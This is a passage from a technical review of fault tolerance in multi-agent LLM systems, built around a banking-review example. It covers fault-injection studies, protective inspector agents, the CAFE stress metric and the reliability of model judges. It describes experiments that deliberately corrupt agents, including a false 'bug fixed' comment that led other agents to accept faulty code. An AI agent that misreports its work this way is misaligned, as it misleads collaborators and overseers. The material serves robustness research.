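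The two experiments therefore disagree partly because they tested different kinds of fault. In the message study, the worker usually had sound evidence and the fault occurred on the way to the next agent. In the faulty-agent study, the worker itself produced the error. The hierarchies also differed, with a single worker in one and several in the other, so the kind of fault alone doesn't explain why hierarchies came last in one experiment and first in the other. The following table lists the faults each arrangement should be able to survive.

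| Arrangement | Evidence lost at the last handoff | Worker makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, one path | No | Only if a later agent catches it |
| One worker, two paths | Yes | Only if a later agent catches it |
| Several workers, each with its own path | Yes | Often, if another worker is right |

The experiments support most of this table. The message study covers the first column for a single worker, and the faulty-agent study covers the second column for one worker and for several. No experiment has yet tested lost messages in a team with several workers on the same question, or a faulty worker in a team with two paths. Losses that occur before the extra path begins come close to that last case, because both paths then depend on the same bad material. The flat team gained nothing under those losses.

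If the worker in Banco Norte's case leaves the caveat about capital out of its summary, a second copy of the summary will lack it too. A second worker that reads the file separately might include the caveat, but a second reading doesn't help if the file itself is wrong.

The faulty-agent experiment is weaker evidence about hierarchies than its ranking suggests. Only two teams represented each structure, and the teams differed in their instructions and number of agents. One linear team and one flat team did only the coding task, where faulty agents did the most damage, while both hierarchical teams did all four tasks. Depending on how the researchers averaged the scores, this difference could have made the hierarchies look better.

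The faulty agent in the hierarchies was also always below the top. A faulty judge would be more dangerous, and results from the other teams are consistent with this. In Camel, a flat team, a "user" agent gives instructions and an "assistant" carries them out. The team solved 25.3% of the coding problems when the user agent was faulty and 29.3% when the assistant was. In a linear team, a faulty product manager reduced the score to 22.0% and a faulty engineer to 26.8%.

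As with messages, errors in code did more harm when they looked normal. Semantic errors lowered scores more than syntax errors did. A comment falsely claiming that a bug was fixed could persuade the other agents to accept the faulty code. Obvious errors sometimes improved the result. In one case, an agent noticed an inserted error and asked for a correction, which also removed an older error that nobody had mentioned.

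### Do independent agents multiply errors by 17?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator holds this to 4.4 times. These figures could easily give the impression that a team without a coordinator makes 17 times as many mistakes. The success rates in the same paper show nothing of the kind:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported amplification |
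|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the success rates. Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and the other teams failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of team failures to single-agent failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, also far below 17.

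The researchers describe the larger figures as an estimate, based on the tokens in each run's log, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is hard to see how this estimate could reach 17.2 for independent agents, which exchange no messages, had no coordination failures in the paper's own count and carried only 58% more overhead than a single agent. The amplification figure alone did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66), though it did in combination with a single agent's score on the task.

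This study measured mistakes that agents made in ordinary work, not the effects of injected faults, so its results cannot be used to rank the arrangements by how well they handle a corrupted file or a lost message. Its independent agents also did not vote, so a wrong statement by one of them stayed in the result even if the others contradicted it.

The study's count of error types is more useful here. In 8.3% of cases, agents with a coordinator left out something the team had already established, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. Contradictions fell from between 12.3% and 18.7% to 9.1%. This fits the idea that a coordinator can catch errors when it reads several agents' work together. The benefit depended on the task. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but 50.3% lower on a crafting game in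 which each step depends on the one before.

### Protecting messages and evidence

The faulty-agent study tested two protections. The "Challenger" is an added instruction for every agent to question what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. The table shows the percentage of coding problems solved by a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

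| Condition | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate errors | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the protections recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty instructions. Code suits this approach because an inspector with the task description can often work out the correct line. But an inspector that receives "10.8%" without its caveat can't tell from the message that a caveat existed, and would have to check the file.

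*When Messages Go Wrong* tested two protections that recover missing information. One resends lost requests and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether evidence has the required contents and belongs to the right item, and fetches it again if not. Across 1,098 runs, resending raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. The evidence check raised it from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete evidence, and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence about the wrong item. Of 106 failures without protection, resending fixed 67.9% and the evidence check fixed the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap.

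The tasks in that comparison could make protection look more effective than it would be on other tasks. The unprotected team succeeded every time even when the researchers replayed an old message, so the comparison can't show whether the check helps against stale evidence. In a separate test on Reddit tasks, the evidence check raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when evidence was incomplete and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. Success without faults was also 77.8%, so the check removed the effect of the fault but did not make the agents better at the tasks.

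A check of this kind needs a list of what the evidence must contain. If the list for a bank review requires a capital ratio, a reporting date and a source, software can reject a message without a date. It can't reject one that lacks a caveat unless the list includes caveats. A false ratio in the right format would also pass. Developers can limit the extra web requests by having the software fetch evidence again only when a message fails the check. This saved two requests per clean run, or 15.4% of the sequential team's requests, compared with fetching the evidence every time.

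Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy avoids the fault. The researchers tested this by altering the evidence on more and more of its routes, with 18 runs for each condition:

| Where the fault struck | Sequential: unprotected → protected | Flat: unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| First handover only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handover and every new delivery | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
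| Every path for evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

With protection, the sequential team recovered only when the replacement evidence arrived intact. The flat team kept working longer because it had a direct path, but it also failed once the fault reached that path.

In all of these runs, the agents' action on the website succeeded, but the runs failed because there was no sound evidence that it had. Repeating the action would have been the wrong remedy, because placing an order again when only the receipt is lost creates a second order.

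## Which architecture holds up best when all the defects arrive together?

In May 2026, at Santander AI Lab, de la Chica and colleagues tested a single-call baseline and several kinds of team on bank files that combined contradictions, surplus detail, vague references and old figures. None of the four teams scored higher than the single call on these perturbed files. This appears to be the only published experiment to make that comparison on such a mixture of defects.

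De la Chica and colleagues call their method CAFE, the Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation. Nassim Taleb coined "antifragile" for things that gain from disorder, and the name refers to the paper's second claim, that the scores varied under stress in a way a later system could learn from. The scores clearly show the loss of quality, but the second claim rests on a calculation in which random scoring error could produce the same result.

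### Quality on clean and perturbed files

The researchers started with 50 clean prompts about banking risk and made ten perturbed versions of each, 500 in total. Every perturbed prompt mixes contradiction, overload, ambiguity and stale dates, each at a designed level. One Banco Norte file has levels of 0.30 for contradiction, 0.66 for overload, 0.16 for ambiguity and 0.56 for stale dates. These levels describe how the prompt was built and don't measure the danger to a reader. For example, this file contains the contradictory note on capital, even though its contradiction level is only 0.30.

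All five architectures in the study answered every prompt. For each prompt, the single-call baseline made one call, the debate made three, the ensemble of three analysts and a consensus builder made four, and the hierarchy of four specialists and a synthesis step made five. The controller, which checks the debate's result, needed at least four.

A model judge scored each answer on coherence, new inferences, handling of contradictions and preservation of structure. The quality score is the average of the four, though the rubric has weaknesses. On the perturbed prompts, the single-call baseline had the highest average, at 0.566. That was 31.8% below its score on the clean prompts, which must have been about 0.83. The ensemble lost the most, at 35.4%, and the other three teams' losses were in between.

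These differences are too small to rank the designs. If the ensemble had also started at 0.83, it would have ended at about 0.54, only 0.03 below the baseline. The paper gives bootstrap intervals, which show how much a result changes when researchers resample the data, for its second claim but not for these averages. Its fit statistics imply that the baseline's scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. If the ten versions of a prompt behave like ten separate prompts, the average over 500 prompts is uncertain by about 0.007, and a gap of 0.03 would be convincing. If they behave like one prompt, the uncertainty is about 0.02, and the gap could easily be chance. Each architecture also has only one scored answer per prompt, so the data include no repeat runs or comparison between base models.

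The result is more informative about teams in general than about how the five rank. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing systems that use different amounts of computation. If a team beats a baseline that uses less, the extra computation may be the reason, but if the baseline does at least as well, the team has shown no benefit from coordination. In the banking study, the teams made three to five calls or more to the baseline's one and scored no higher.

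*PACE* also contains a theorem that fits this experiment. Let Y be the correct answer, X the prompt that every agent reads, and H everything the agents write to each other. If no agent has evidence of its own, then

I(Y; H | X) = 0

which means that the messages contain no information about the answer beyond what the prompt already contained. An optimist and a pessimist who discuss the note on Banco Norte's capital cannot find out which half of it is true. The theorem assumes a perfect reader, though, and a language model that overlooks the note the first time might still notice it when another agent brings it up. So the theorem does not prove that the teams had to fail. It explains why any gain could only have come from more careful reading.

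As an example of how the answers changed, the table gives each architecture's verdict on Banco Norte, first for the clean file and then for the version with the contradictory capital note.

| Architecture | Clean file | Perturbed file |
|---|---|---|
| Single-call baseline | Moderate | Moderate to high, watchlist |
| Debate | Moderate, negative outlook | Moderate to high |
| Controller | Moderate, amber | Heightened monitoring, negative bias |
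| Hierarchy | Moderate to high | High |
| Ensemble | Moderate to high, elevated watch | High |

All five architectures gave more cautious ratings. A supervisor could defend that, since the file now contains a statement that capital is below the recovery trigger. The reasons matter more than the ratings. In the published extracts, the controller's answer is that inconsistent data and dates make the bank's true risk uncertain, and the debate and ensemble answers also mention poor data. The baseline and hierarchy answers base their higher ratings on the bank's finances. These extracts are only about a sentence long, and the full answers may well discuss the data elsewhere. But a reader who saw only the summary would take the hierarchy's "high" rating as a sign of trouble at the bank, when it partly reflects defects in the file.

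### From judge's scores to "effective stress"

De la Chica and colleagues do not claim that any architecture improved under stress. Their second claim concerns how the scores varied, and they reach it in three steps:

1. For each architecture, they fit a response surface, a polynomial formula that predicts the judge's four scores from the four designed levels.
2. They run the formula backwards. For each answer, software searches for the levels that would best explain the scores the answer received. If a file with a mild contradiction gets the scores that usually go with a severe one, its inferred contradiction level is high. A penalty keeps the search close to an anchor value.
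3. They compare the spread of the inferred levels, which they call the observed effective stress, with the spread of the designed levels.

To measure spread they use Jensen dispersion, the average of a convex function minus the function of the average:

J(X) = E[φ(X)] − φ(E[X]), with φ(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²

Here x₁ to x₄ are the levels of the four defects and E is the average over all files. Because φ is a sum of squares, J equals the sum of the four variances. The Jensen gap is then

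gap = J(inferred levels) − J(designed levels)

A gap above 0.01 counts as "antifragility-compatible", one below −0.01 as fragile, and anything between as resilient. The designed spread was 0.186 for four architectures and 0.187 for the controller, which was missing two of its 500 perturbed answers. The last column of the table gives the response surface's root-mean-square error against the judge's scores, averaged over the four.

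| Architecture | Inferred spread | Jensen gap | 95% interval | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.284 | 0.098 | 0.082 to 0.115 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchy | 0.273 | 0.087 | 0.072 to 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Controller | 0.268 | 0.081 | 0.067 to 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Single-call baseline | 0.265 | 0.079 | 0.066 to 0.094 | 0.104 |
| Debate | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.065 to 0.093 | 0.113 |

All five gaps are well above the threshold. De la Chica and colleagues argue that stress reveals structured differences between answers, which a system with a memory or an adaptive router could learn from. They consider the ensemble the most promising candidate because it has the largest gap, although it also lost the most quality. They state that their experiment covers only detection and that no system in it learned anything.

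### Can scoring error alone produce the gap?

A short piece of algebra, which is not taken from the paper but follows from its formula, shows why a positive gap is weak evidence. Call the difference between an inferred level and the designed one e, so that inferred = designed + e. The variance of a sum then gives

gap = Σ Var(eᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(designedᵢ, eᵢ)

where both sums run over the four defects. Suppose e is pure error, unrelated to the designed levels. The covariances are then zero, and the gap equals the total variance of the error. Variance cannot be negative, so any error at all makes the gap positive.

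Noise alone can push the gap between the variances of the inferred and designed levels past the threshold, even when the answers respond to a defect exactly as designed. For example, two files might have designed levels of 0.2 and 0.6 for a single defect, with a variance of 0.04. If each file gets two answers, and noise makes the inferred level 0.2 too low for one and 0.2 too high for the other, the inferred levels are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.08. The gap is 0.04, four times the threshold.

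In the banking study, independent errors with a standard deviation of about 0.14 in each level would account for the baseline's whole gap. Errors of that size are plausible because the response surface missed the baseline's scores by about 0.10, and scores change little unless the defect levels change a lot. In each of the three published versions of the Banco Norte file, the levels add up to about 1.7, but perturbation lowered the baseline's quality by only 0.26 on average. To fit a small miss in a score by changing the levels, the software may therefore have to change them a lot, though the penalty limits the size of the change.

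Ranking the architectures by the size of their misses also gives almost the same order as ranking them by gap. The ensemble has the largest miss and the largest gap, followed on both measures by the hierarchy and then the controller. Only debate and the single-call baseline swap places, and their gaps differ by less than 0.001. With only five architectures, this could be coincidence, but we would expect this pattern if the gap mostly measured how erratic the scores were.

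The baseline's gap could also reflect a regular exaggeration of stress, which is closer to what de la Chica and colleagues have in mind. If every inferred level lay 19% further from its average than the designed one, with no random error, the gap would be the same 0.079. A later system could in principle correct for such an exaggeration. The gap cannot distinguish it from noise, and neither can the bootstrap intervals, because every resample contains the same scoring errors as the original data. This matters because the researchers offer CAFE as a safeguard against training a system on noise.

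A useful control keeps the original surface and shuffles only its misses, the differences between the judge's scores and the scores the surface predicts. For each file, the tester takes the predicted scores, adds to each the miss from a randomly chosen other answer, and infers the levels again. If these artificial scores also produce a gap of about 0.08, noise is enough to explain the real gap. If their gap is much smaller, something in the real scores needs explaining. Shuffling the judge's scores themselves would give a result that is hard to interpret. Those scores would have no relation to the defects, so the fitted surface would be nearly flat, and the penalty rather than the scores would decide the inferred levels.

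The researchers could also divide the gap using a second formula they have already fitted, which maps designed levels to inferred ones. The extra spread in that formula's predictions would be the regular part, and the spread it doesn't predict would be an upper limit on what comes from noise.

The gap does not require a team, whatever its cause. The single-call baseline's gap is slightly larger than the debate's, and its interval overlaps those of all four teams.

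### Sending each defect to a different architecture

De la Chica and colleagues also broke the result down by defect. The table shows how much larger the standard deviation was for each inferred level than for the designed level.

| Architecture | Contradiction | Overload | Ambiguity | Stale dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call baseline | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| Hierarchy | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
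| Debate | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.054 |
| Controller | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.052 |

Debate spread contradiction the most, the controller spread stale dates the most, and the other three spread ambiguity the most. The researchers connect this with each design's job, since debate is meant to bring out disagreement and the controller checks for mixed dates. But the leads are tiny (for contradiction, 0.060 for debate against 0.057 for the hierarchy), and the table has no intervals. Only debate's 0.028 for ambiguity stands out, at about half the level of the others. The baseline has no division of labour, yet its profile looks much like those of the hierarchy and the ensemble.

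De la Chica and colleagues use these patterns to propose routing files by defect. Files full of contradictions would go to a debate, files with mixed dates to a date checker, and overloaded files to agents that split or summarise them. Nobody has tested this on their files, and the table gives little reason to expect it to work. A wide spread in inferred contradiction means the debate's scores varied as if some files were far more contradictory than they were. That could happen because debate handles contradictions unreliably, which would be a reason to send contradictory files elsewhere.

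The researchers could first test a router without new model calls, because all five architectures answered the same files. They could use half of the 50 prompts to find which architecture scored best for each mixture of defects, then use those results to choose an architecture for each prompt in the other half. If this did no better than always choosing the single call, there would be no reason to use a router.

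A router must also recognise the defect, which is difficult even when there is only one. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025) sorts 458 search queries by why their sources disagreed. Conflicts arose because a question had several compatible answers, because it was a matter of opinion, or because a source was outdated or wrong. Telling a model the true type of conflict raised the share of replies that handled it appropriately by about 24 percentage points. This is the best evidence that different defects need different treatment, although it concerns instructions to one answering model, not a choice between teams.

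Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested whether software can identify the type of conflict by itself. On 406 of the queries, they compared ordinary language models with eleven "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The decision models chose the right type for 50% to 67% of these queries, and the best language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for 70%. Always answering "no conflict" would have been right for 35%. For eight of the eleven decision models, sending Gemini only the quarter of queries with the least confident predictions gave accuracy statistically similar to using Gemini for everything, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

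At 70% accuracy, routing helps on average only if a wrong choice does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right choice does good. At 50%, the harm must be smaller than the benefit. Nobody has measured either the harm or the benefit for teams. Stale information could be a particular weakness, because Khatri and colleagues found that publication dates had no measurable effect on the decision models' choices. In the Banco Norte file, the reporting periods are the main sign that some of the material is old.

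The labels in that test also assume one cause per query. The Banco Norte file with the capital note has all four defects, and overload has the highest level. A router that went by level would therefore send the file to a summariser, which might cut the contradictory note along with the surplus caveats. Running several checks on every file would avoid having to choose one defect, but it would take more calls and would no longer be routing.

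### Other comparisons on damaged inputs

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) is the nearest comparison to the banking study, but it damages the input in only one way at a time. It gave a single call and five team designs the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers, on questions that required several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens and undamaged input, the single call was right 41.8% of the time on average, debate 38.8%, and a sequential team, in which workers take successive steps and pass on their results, 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, debate almost matched the single call, with 42.0% to the single call's 42.6%.

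They then damaged the context for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and compared the single call with the sequential team at 1,000 tokens. In separate tests, they deleted words, masked them, replaced them with random ones, or added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. The single call did better when 30% of the text was masked or replaced, but the team did better at 70%. The team never gained a clear lead when words were deleted, and the single call stayed ahead throughout when irrelevant sentences were added.

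Tran and Kiela suggest that separate steps help when one line of reasoning can no longer tell useful text from misleading text. That may be so, but a random word in the middle of a sentence looks wrong, whereas a defect such as "below the recovery trigger" reads normally. Of their four kinds of damage, irrelevant sentences are the most like a defect in the bank files, because they resemble overload, and the multi-agent team was never ahead on those.

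Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave every fact-checking system the same packets, which mixed evidence for a claim with passages written for other claims. A single call to a 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 of 300 claims. A vote over five calls, each with the passages in a different order, was right on 196.

In this study's team, called a Tribunal, two agents proposed quotations for and against the claim, code checked that the quotations were genuine, and an auditor judged each one without being told whether it had been proposed for or against the claim. Code then derived a verdict from the quotations that passed, or abstained. The Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims, so it was right on only 153 to 164, depending on which models filled the roles. But using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one,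 and the 9-billion-parameter model's otherwise, raised that model's total from 186 correct to 195, about the same as the vote at a similar cost.

Using a larger model from the same family, with 27 billion parameters, did not solve the problem either. It was right on 156 claims because it declined to decide far more often. Every packet contained the irrelevant passages, so the study compares designs on cluttered evidence but does not measure how much the clutter hurt each design's performance.

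Teams appear much stronger when several faults affect the agents but not the question. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, tested software-writing systems in which some agents stopped working, some prompts had words removed or swapped, and some outputs were damaged in the same way. All the systems used GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of these systems completed when building programs with graphical interfaces.

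| System | No faults | Agents stopped | Prompts damaged | Outputs damaged | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 68.1 | 4.5 | 19.3 | 47.4 | 1.6 |
| AgentVerse | 66.5 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 37.9 | 26.4 |
| EvoMAC | 72.8 | 48.0 | 52.2 | 63.7 | 24.4 |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 67.9 | 65.7 |

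The Challenger and Inspector protections recovered most of the lost performance in the older experiment with faulty coders. In this one, they coped fairly well with damaged outputs but collapsed when agents stopped, because an inspector can correct a message but cannot write one that was never sent. Lee and colleagues' MA-Mesh can replace the missing agent. A proxy beside each agent checks its work against the requirements of its role and asks for another attempt if the work falls short. After repeated failures, or if no reply arrives in time, another agent sets up a substitute with a revised role description.

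The comparison disadvantages the single agent. No other agent reads its output, so the damage presumably struck its finished code, which could not then be repaired. The mixture of all three faults also sometimes did less harm than stopped agents alone. The single agent completed no tasks when agents stopped but 4% under the mixture, and AgentVerse showed the same pattern on a second set of tasks, in web development. This could be chance, or the mixture may have used milder doses. MA-Mesh's advantage is far too large for either to explain, but its retries and substitutes use extra calls, and its designers chose the faults.

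A substitute agent works from the same request as the agent it replaces, so it helps when the original crashed but not when the request itself is defective.

Benchmarks for single agents show how a fuller test of mixed defects might look. *AgentPerturb* (2026) damages one target in each test case, which makes failures easy to trace but excludes mixtures. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines three levels of change to the user's instructions with two levels of tool failure, which can show whether the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For the four defects in the bank files, the same approach would need 16 versions of each prompt, one for every combination of defects present or absent. Fifty prompts would give 800 files for each architecture, not many more than the 550 that de la Chica and colleagues used. The comparison should also include a vote over as many single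 calls as the largest team makes.

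## How can the quality of an answer to a defective input be measured?

When a tester misspells a question, the reply can still be graded against the answer to the clean version. A contradiction can make that answer useless for grading. Suppose the right rating for the clean Banco Norte file is "moderate". Once the internal note contradicts itself on capital, nothing in the file shows whether that rating still holds. The best reply may then contain no rating, but a team that did no work may also give none, so a missing rating doesn't show whether the reply is good.

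### Two replies and two rubrics

A rubric is a list of requirements, each worth a number of marks. Suppose two teams review the contradictory file. Team A rates the bank "moderate", calls capital of 10.8% adequate and advises the bank to rely less on short-term funding. Team B withholds a rating because the note's two statements about capital cannot both be true. It reports that credit quality looks sound and liquidity looks thin, and asks the bank for its latest capital filing and the level of its recovery trigger.

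| Requirement | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness rubric** | | |
| Gives a clear risk rating (1) | 1 | 0 |
| Matches the rating for the clean file (2) | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends specific measures (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Contradiction rubric** | | |
| Identifies both conflicting statements (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Explains which conclusion depends on them (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Names evidence that would settle the matter (1) | 0 | 1 |
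| Draws the conclusions that other figures support (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 4 | 1 | 4 |

The rubric should depend on how the supervisor will use the review. A supervisor who has to rank forty banks by this evening needs some rating for each, while one deciding whether to intervene in a bank needs to know that its capital position is in doubt.

If the second rubric only required naming the contradiction, a team could earn full marks with an evasive reply such as "the file is inconsistent about capital, so no assessment is possible". Under the last two requirements, this reply loses marks because it neither asks for evidence nor uses the sound figures. The tester should also count false alarms on clean files, as well as needless requests for clarification.

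### What the judge in the banking study measured

De la Chica and colleagues used a model judge that reads only the prompt and the answer. It deducts marks for unsupported claims, for ignoring contradictions, old dates or surplus detail, and for overconfidence about ambiguous material. It has no answer key, so it cannot check whether a rating such as "moderate" is correct.

Most of these penalties hardly apply to clean prompts, which contain few such defects. A team that gave the same answer to both versions of a file would score lower on the perturbed one. The fall of about a third in average scores therefore reflects both worse answers and extra penalties, so it does not measure how much the answers themselves deteriorated. The penalties are not unfair, since the researchers told every architecture to deal with these defects explicitly.

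A tester could separate the effect of judging against a perturbed prompt from the effect of the team changing its answer. To do this, the judge would score the team's answer to the clean prompt against both prompts. Suppose that answer scores 0.83 against the clean prompt and 0.50 against the perturbed one, and the team's actual answer to the perturbed prompt scores 0.57. Judging against the perturbed prompt then lowered the score by 0.33, and the team raised it by 0.07 by adapting its answer.

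How well the study's response surface fits the judge's scores also gives some evidence about the judge. The designed defects explained 24 to 35% of the variance in scores for resolving contradictions, depending on the architecture, and 67 to 72% for preserving structure. De la Chica and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of modeling how fine details are reconciled.

A low percentage could mean that the judge marks contradictions erratically, that the answers really differ in how well they handle a contradiction, or that the designed level is a poor guide to how hard the contradiction is to resolve. The study has no repeat marking or human scores to distinguish these explanations.

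A high percentage also doesn't show that the judge is accurate. If the judge deducted marks for every old date in the prompt, regardless of how the answer handled it, the response surface could predict its scores almost perfectly. The fit also includes the 50 clean files, so part of what it explains may be just the difference between clean and perturbed files. A more direct test would be to give the judge the replies from Team A, Team B and the evasive team, and check whether it ranks them as a bank supervisor would.

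### How closely do model judges match people?

Percentage agreement can mislead when most answers get the same mark. If two judges each fail 90% of answers at random, they agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random judges have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

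Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested language model judges on 2,458 yes-or-no requirements for research reports and records of coding work. Two groups of people independently labelled whether each requirement was met, agreed on 90.4% (κ = 0.81), and then resolved their disagreements to produce the final labels. The best judges were right 94.7% of the time on the reports and 89.4% on the coding records, averaging their accuracy on met and unmet requirements. This was close to human performance, since the people's initial labels scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final ones. The weakest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did little better than chance on the reports.

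Grading an answer is harder when the input file is defective. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including demands for the "most up-to-date" information with no fixed date or source. A judge grading an answer to a stale file has to apply the same kind of requirement.

Even a good judge can distort a rare result. Suppose 10% of answers report the contradiction, and the judge is right 90% of the time about both those that do and those that don't. It will credit 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of answers with reporting it, nearly twice the true share. If a human-checked sample supplies the judge's error rates, a tester can correct the total:

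true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. This corrects the average, but the marks of individual answers can still be wrong.

Cautious answers may be marked down most when the judge has a marking key. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in 0.9%. Accuracy was 62.1% by the judge's marks and 72.0% by people's. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific, as a provisional rating can also be.

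Without a clear answer key, judges can also give too much credit. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested answers to underspecified questions about images. The judge's scores correlated well with human ratings (0.82), and most disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. Keyword matching might lead a judge to credit the evasive reply on Banco Norte because it contains the word "inconsistent".

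Partial credit adds further disagreement. *AuthTrace* (2026) scored answers from 0 to 3, and people and judges disagreed mainly over whether an answer deserved 1 or 2. This favours yes-or-no requirements over the sliding scale of the banking study. *EvidentialRAG* describes a similar approach in a human audit of 200 replies, where two people separately labelled whether the evidence supported each reply, whether the reply contradicted the evidence, whether it recognised a conflict, and whether any refusal was appropriate.

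Sometimes people don't agree well enough to provide a standard. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a scientific search product, the average kappa was 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between an expert and the better of two judges. Because expert agreement fell below the minimum they had set in advance, the evaluators drew no conclusion about whether either judge was adequate. Agreement among people was higher in *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research integrity, but it was lowest for prompts classed as covert. A contradiction buried in a bank's caveats may be similarly hard to mark.

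### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

A judge can make the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two models each marked 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave identical marks all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its marks had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average marks of nine people and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical marks for 92.3% and had a correlation of 0.34. Both models are old and small, so these figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of current judges. But they show why repeatability is a poor substitute for human checks. This also applies to the judge in the banking study, which its designers describe as deterministic.

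Two different judges can also share a bias. In *Beyond the Document* (2026), agreement (kappa) between two judges ranged from 0.86 to 0.95, but both judges and the model that wrote the questions belong to the Claude family. Agreement also depends on whether there is a record to check the answer against. When a second judge re-marked molecular cloning designs in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tasks with experimental records and 0.65 for construction tasks.

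A vote among judges can fail when they share biases, so Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, propose that they debate instead. Their proof that debate beats voting assumes that at least one judge starts with the right understanding of the task, and that this understanding makes a correct judgment more likely than any other understanding does. They accept that the second assumption may weaken when a task is highly ambiguous. The proof gives no assurance that debate beats voting if a contradictory file has no single right reading.

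### Checks that rely less on a judge's opinion

The simplest alternative is to choose defects that leave the right answer unchanged. Misspellings and irrelevant sentences often do, and so do some contradictions. *DRAGged into Conflicts* classifies conflicts caused by outdated or false sources as having a verifiable answer, so a tester can mark responses against it. But a team of agents may give that answer without noticing the conflict, and the method excludes every input that has no right answer.

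Lai and colleagues built 600 computer tasks in which agents' reports conflict with other evidence, and used software to write the marking scheme. For each task, the software sets the decisive fact, runs a reference solution, records the changes it makes and turns them into checks. This shows that at least one series of actions can pass, but the checks might reject a good solution that makes different changes.

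About 35% of the required checks are ordinary code. A model judge marks the rest three times and decides by vote, which was unanimous 97.5% of the time. When two Claude models re-marked the same work, their kappas with the original verdicts were 0.92 and 0.90. Lai and colleagues did not compare the judges with people, so these figures are evidence that the marking is stable but not that it is correct.

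### Breaking one rule and restoring it

A right answer can also hide a fault in how the team worked. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, tests four kinds of team rules, which govern which agent receives which information, which reports count as evidence, how shared records stay up to date, and how a decision becomes an action.

In one task, source agents pass reports to an aggregator that must choose between the verdicts BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports, each weighted two, support BETA. Two reports, each weighted three, support DELTA, but they are copies of one news story. The aggregator is supposed to count copies once, so BETA should win four to three. If the aggregator counts both copies, DELTA leads six to four.

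Running the whole team again with a broken rule would be a poor test, because the agents might write different reports the second time. Han instead freezes the run just before the rule acts and continues it in three ways, with the rule unchanged, broken and restored. The restored version checks that undoing the change undoes the damage:

damage = average success with the rule unchanged or restored − success with the rule broken

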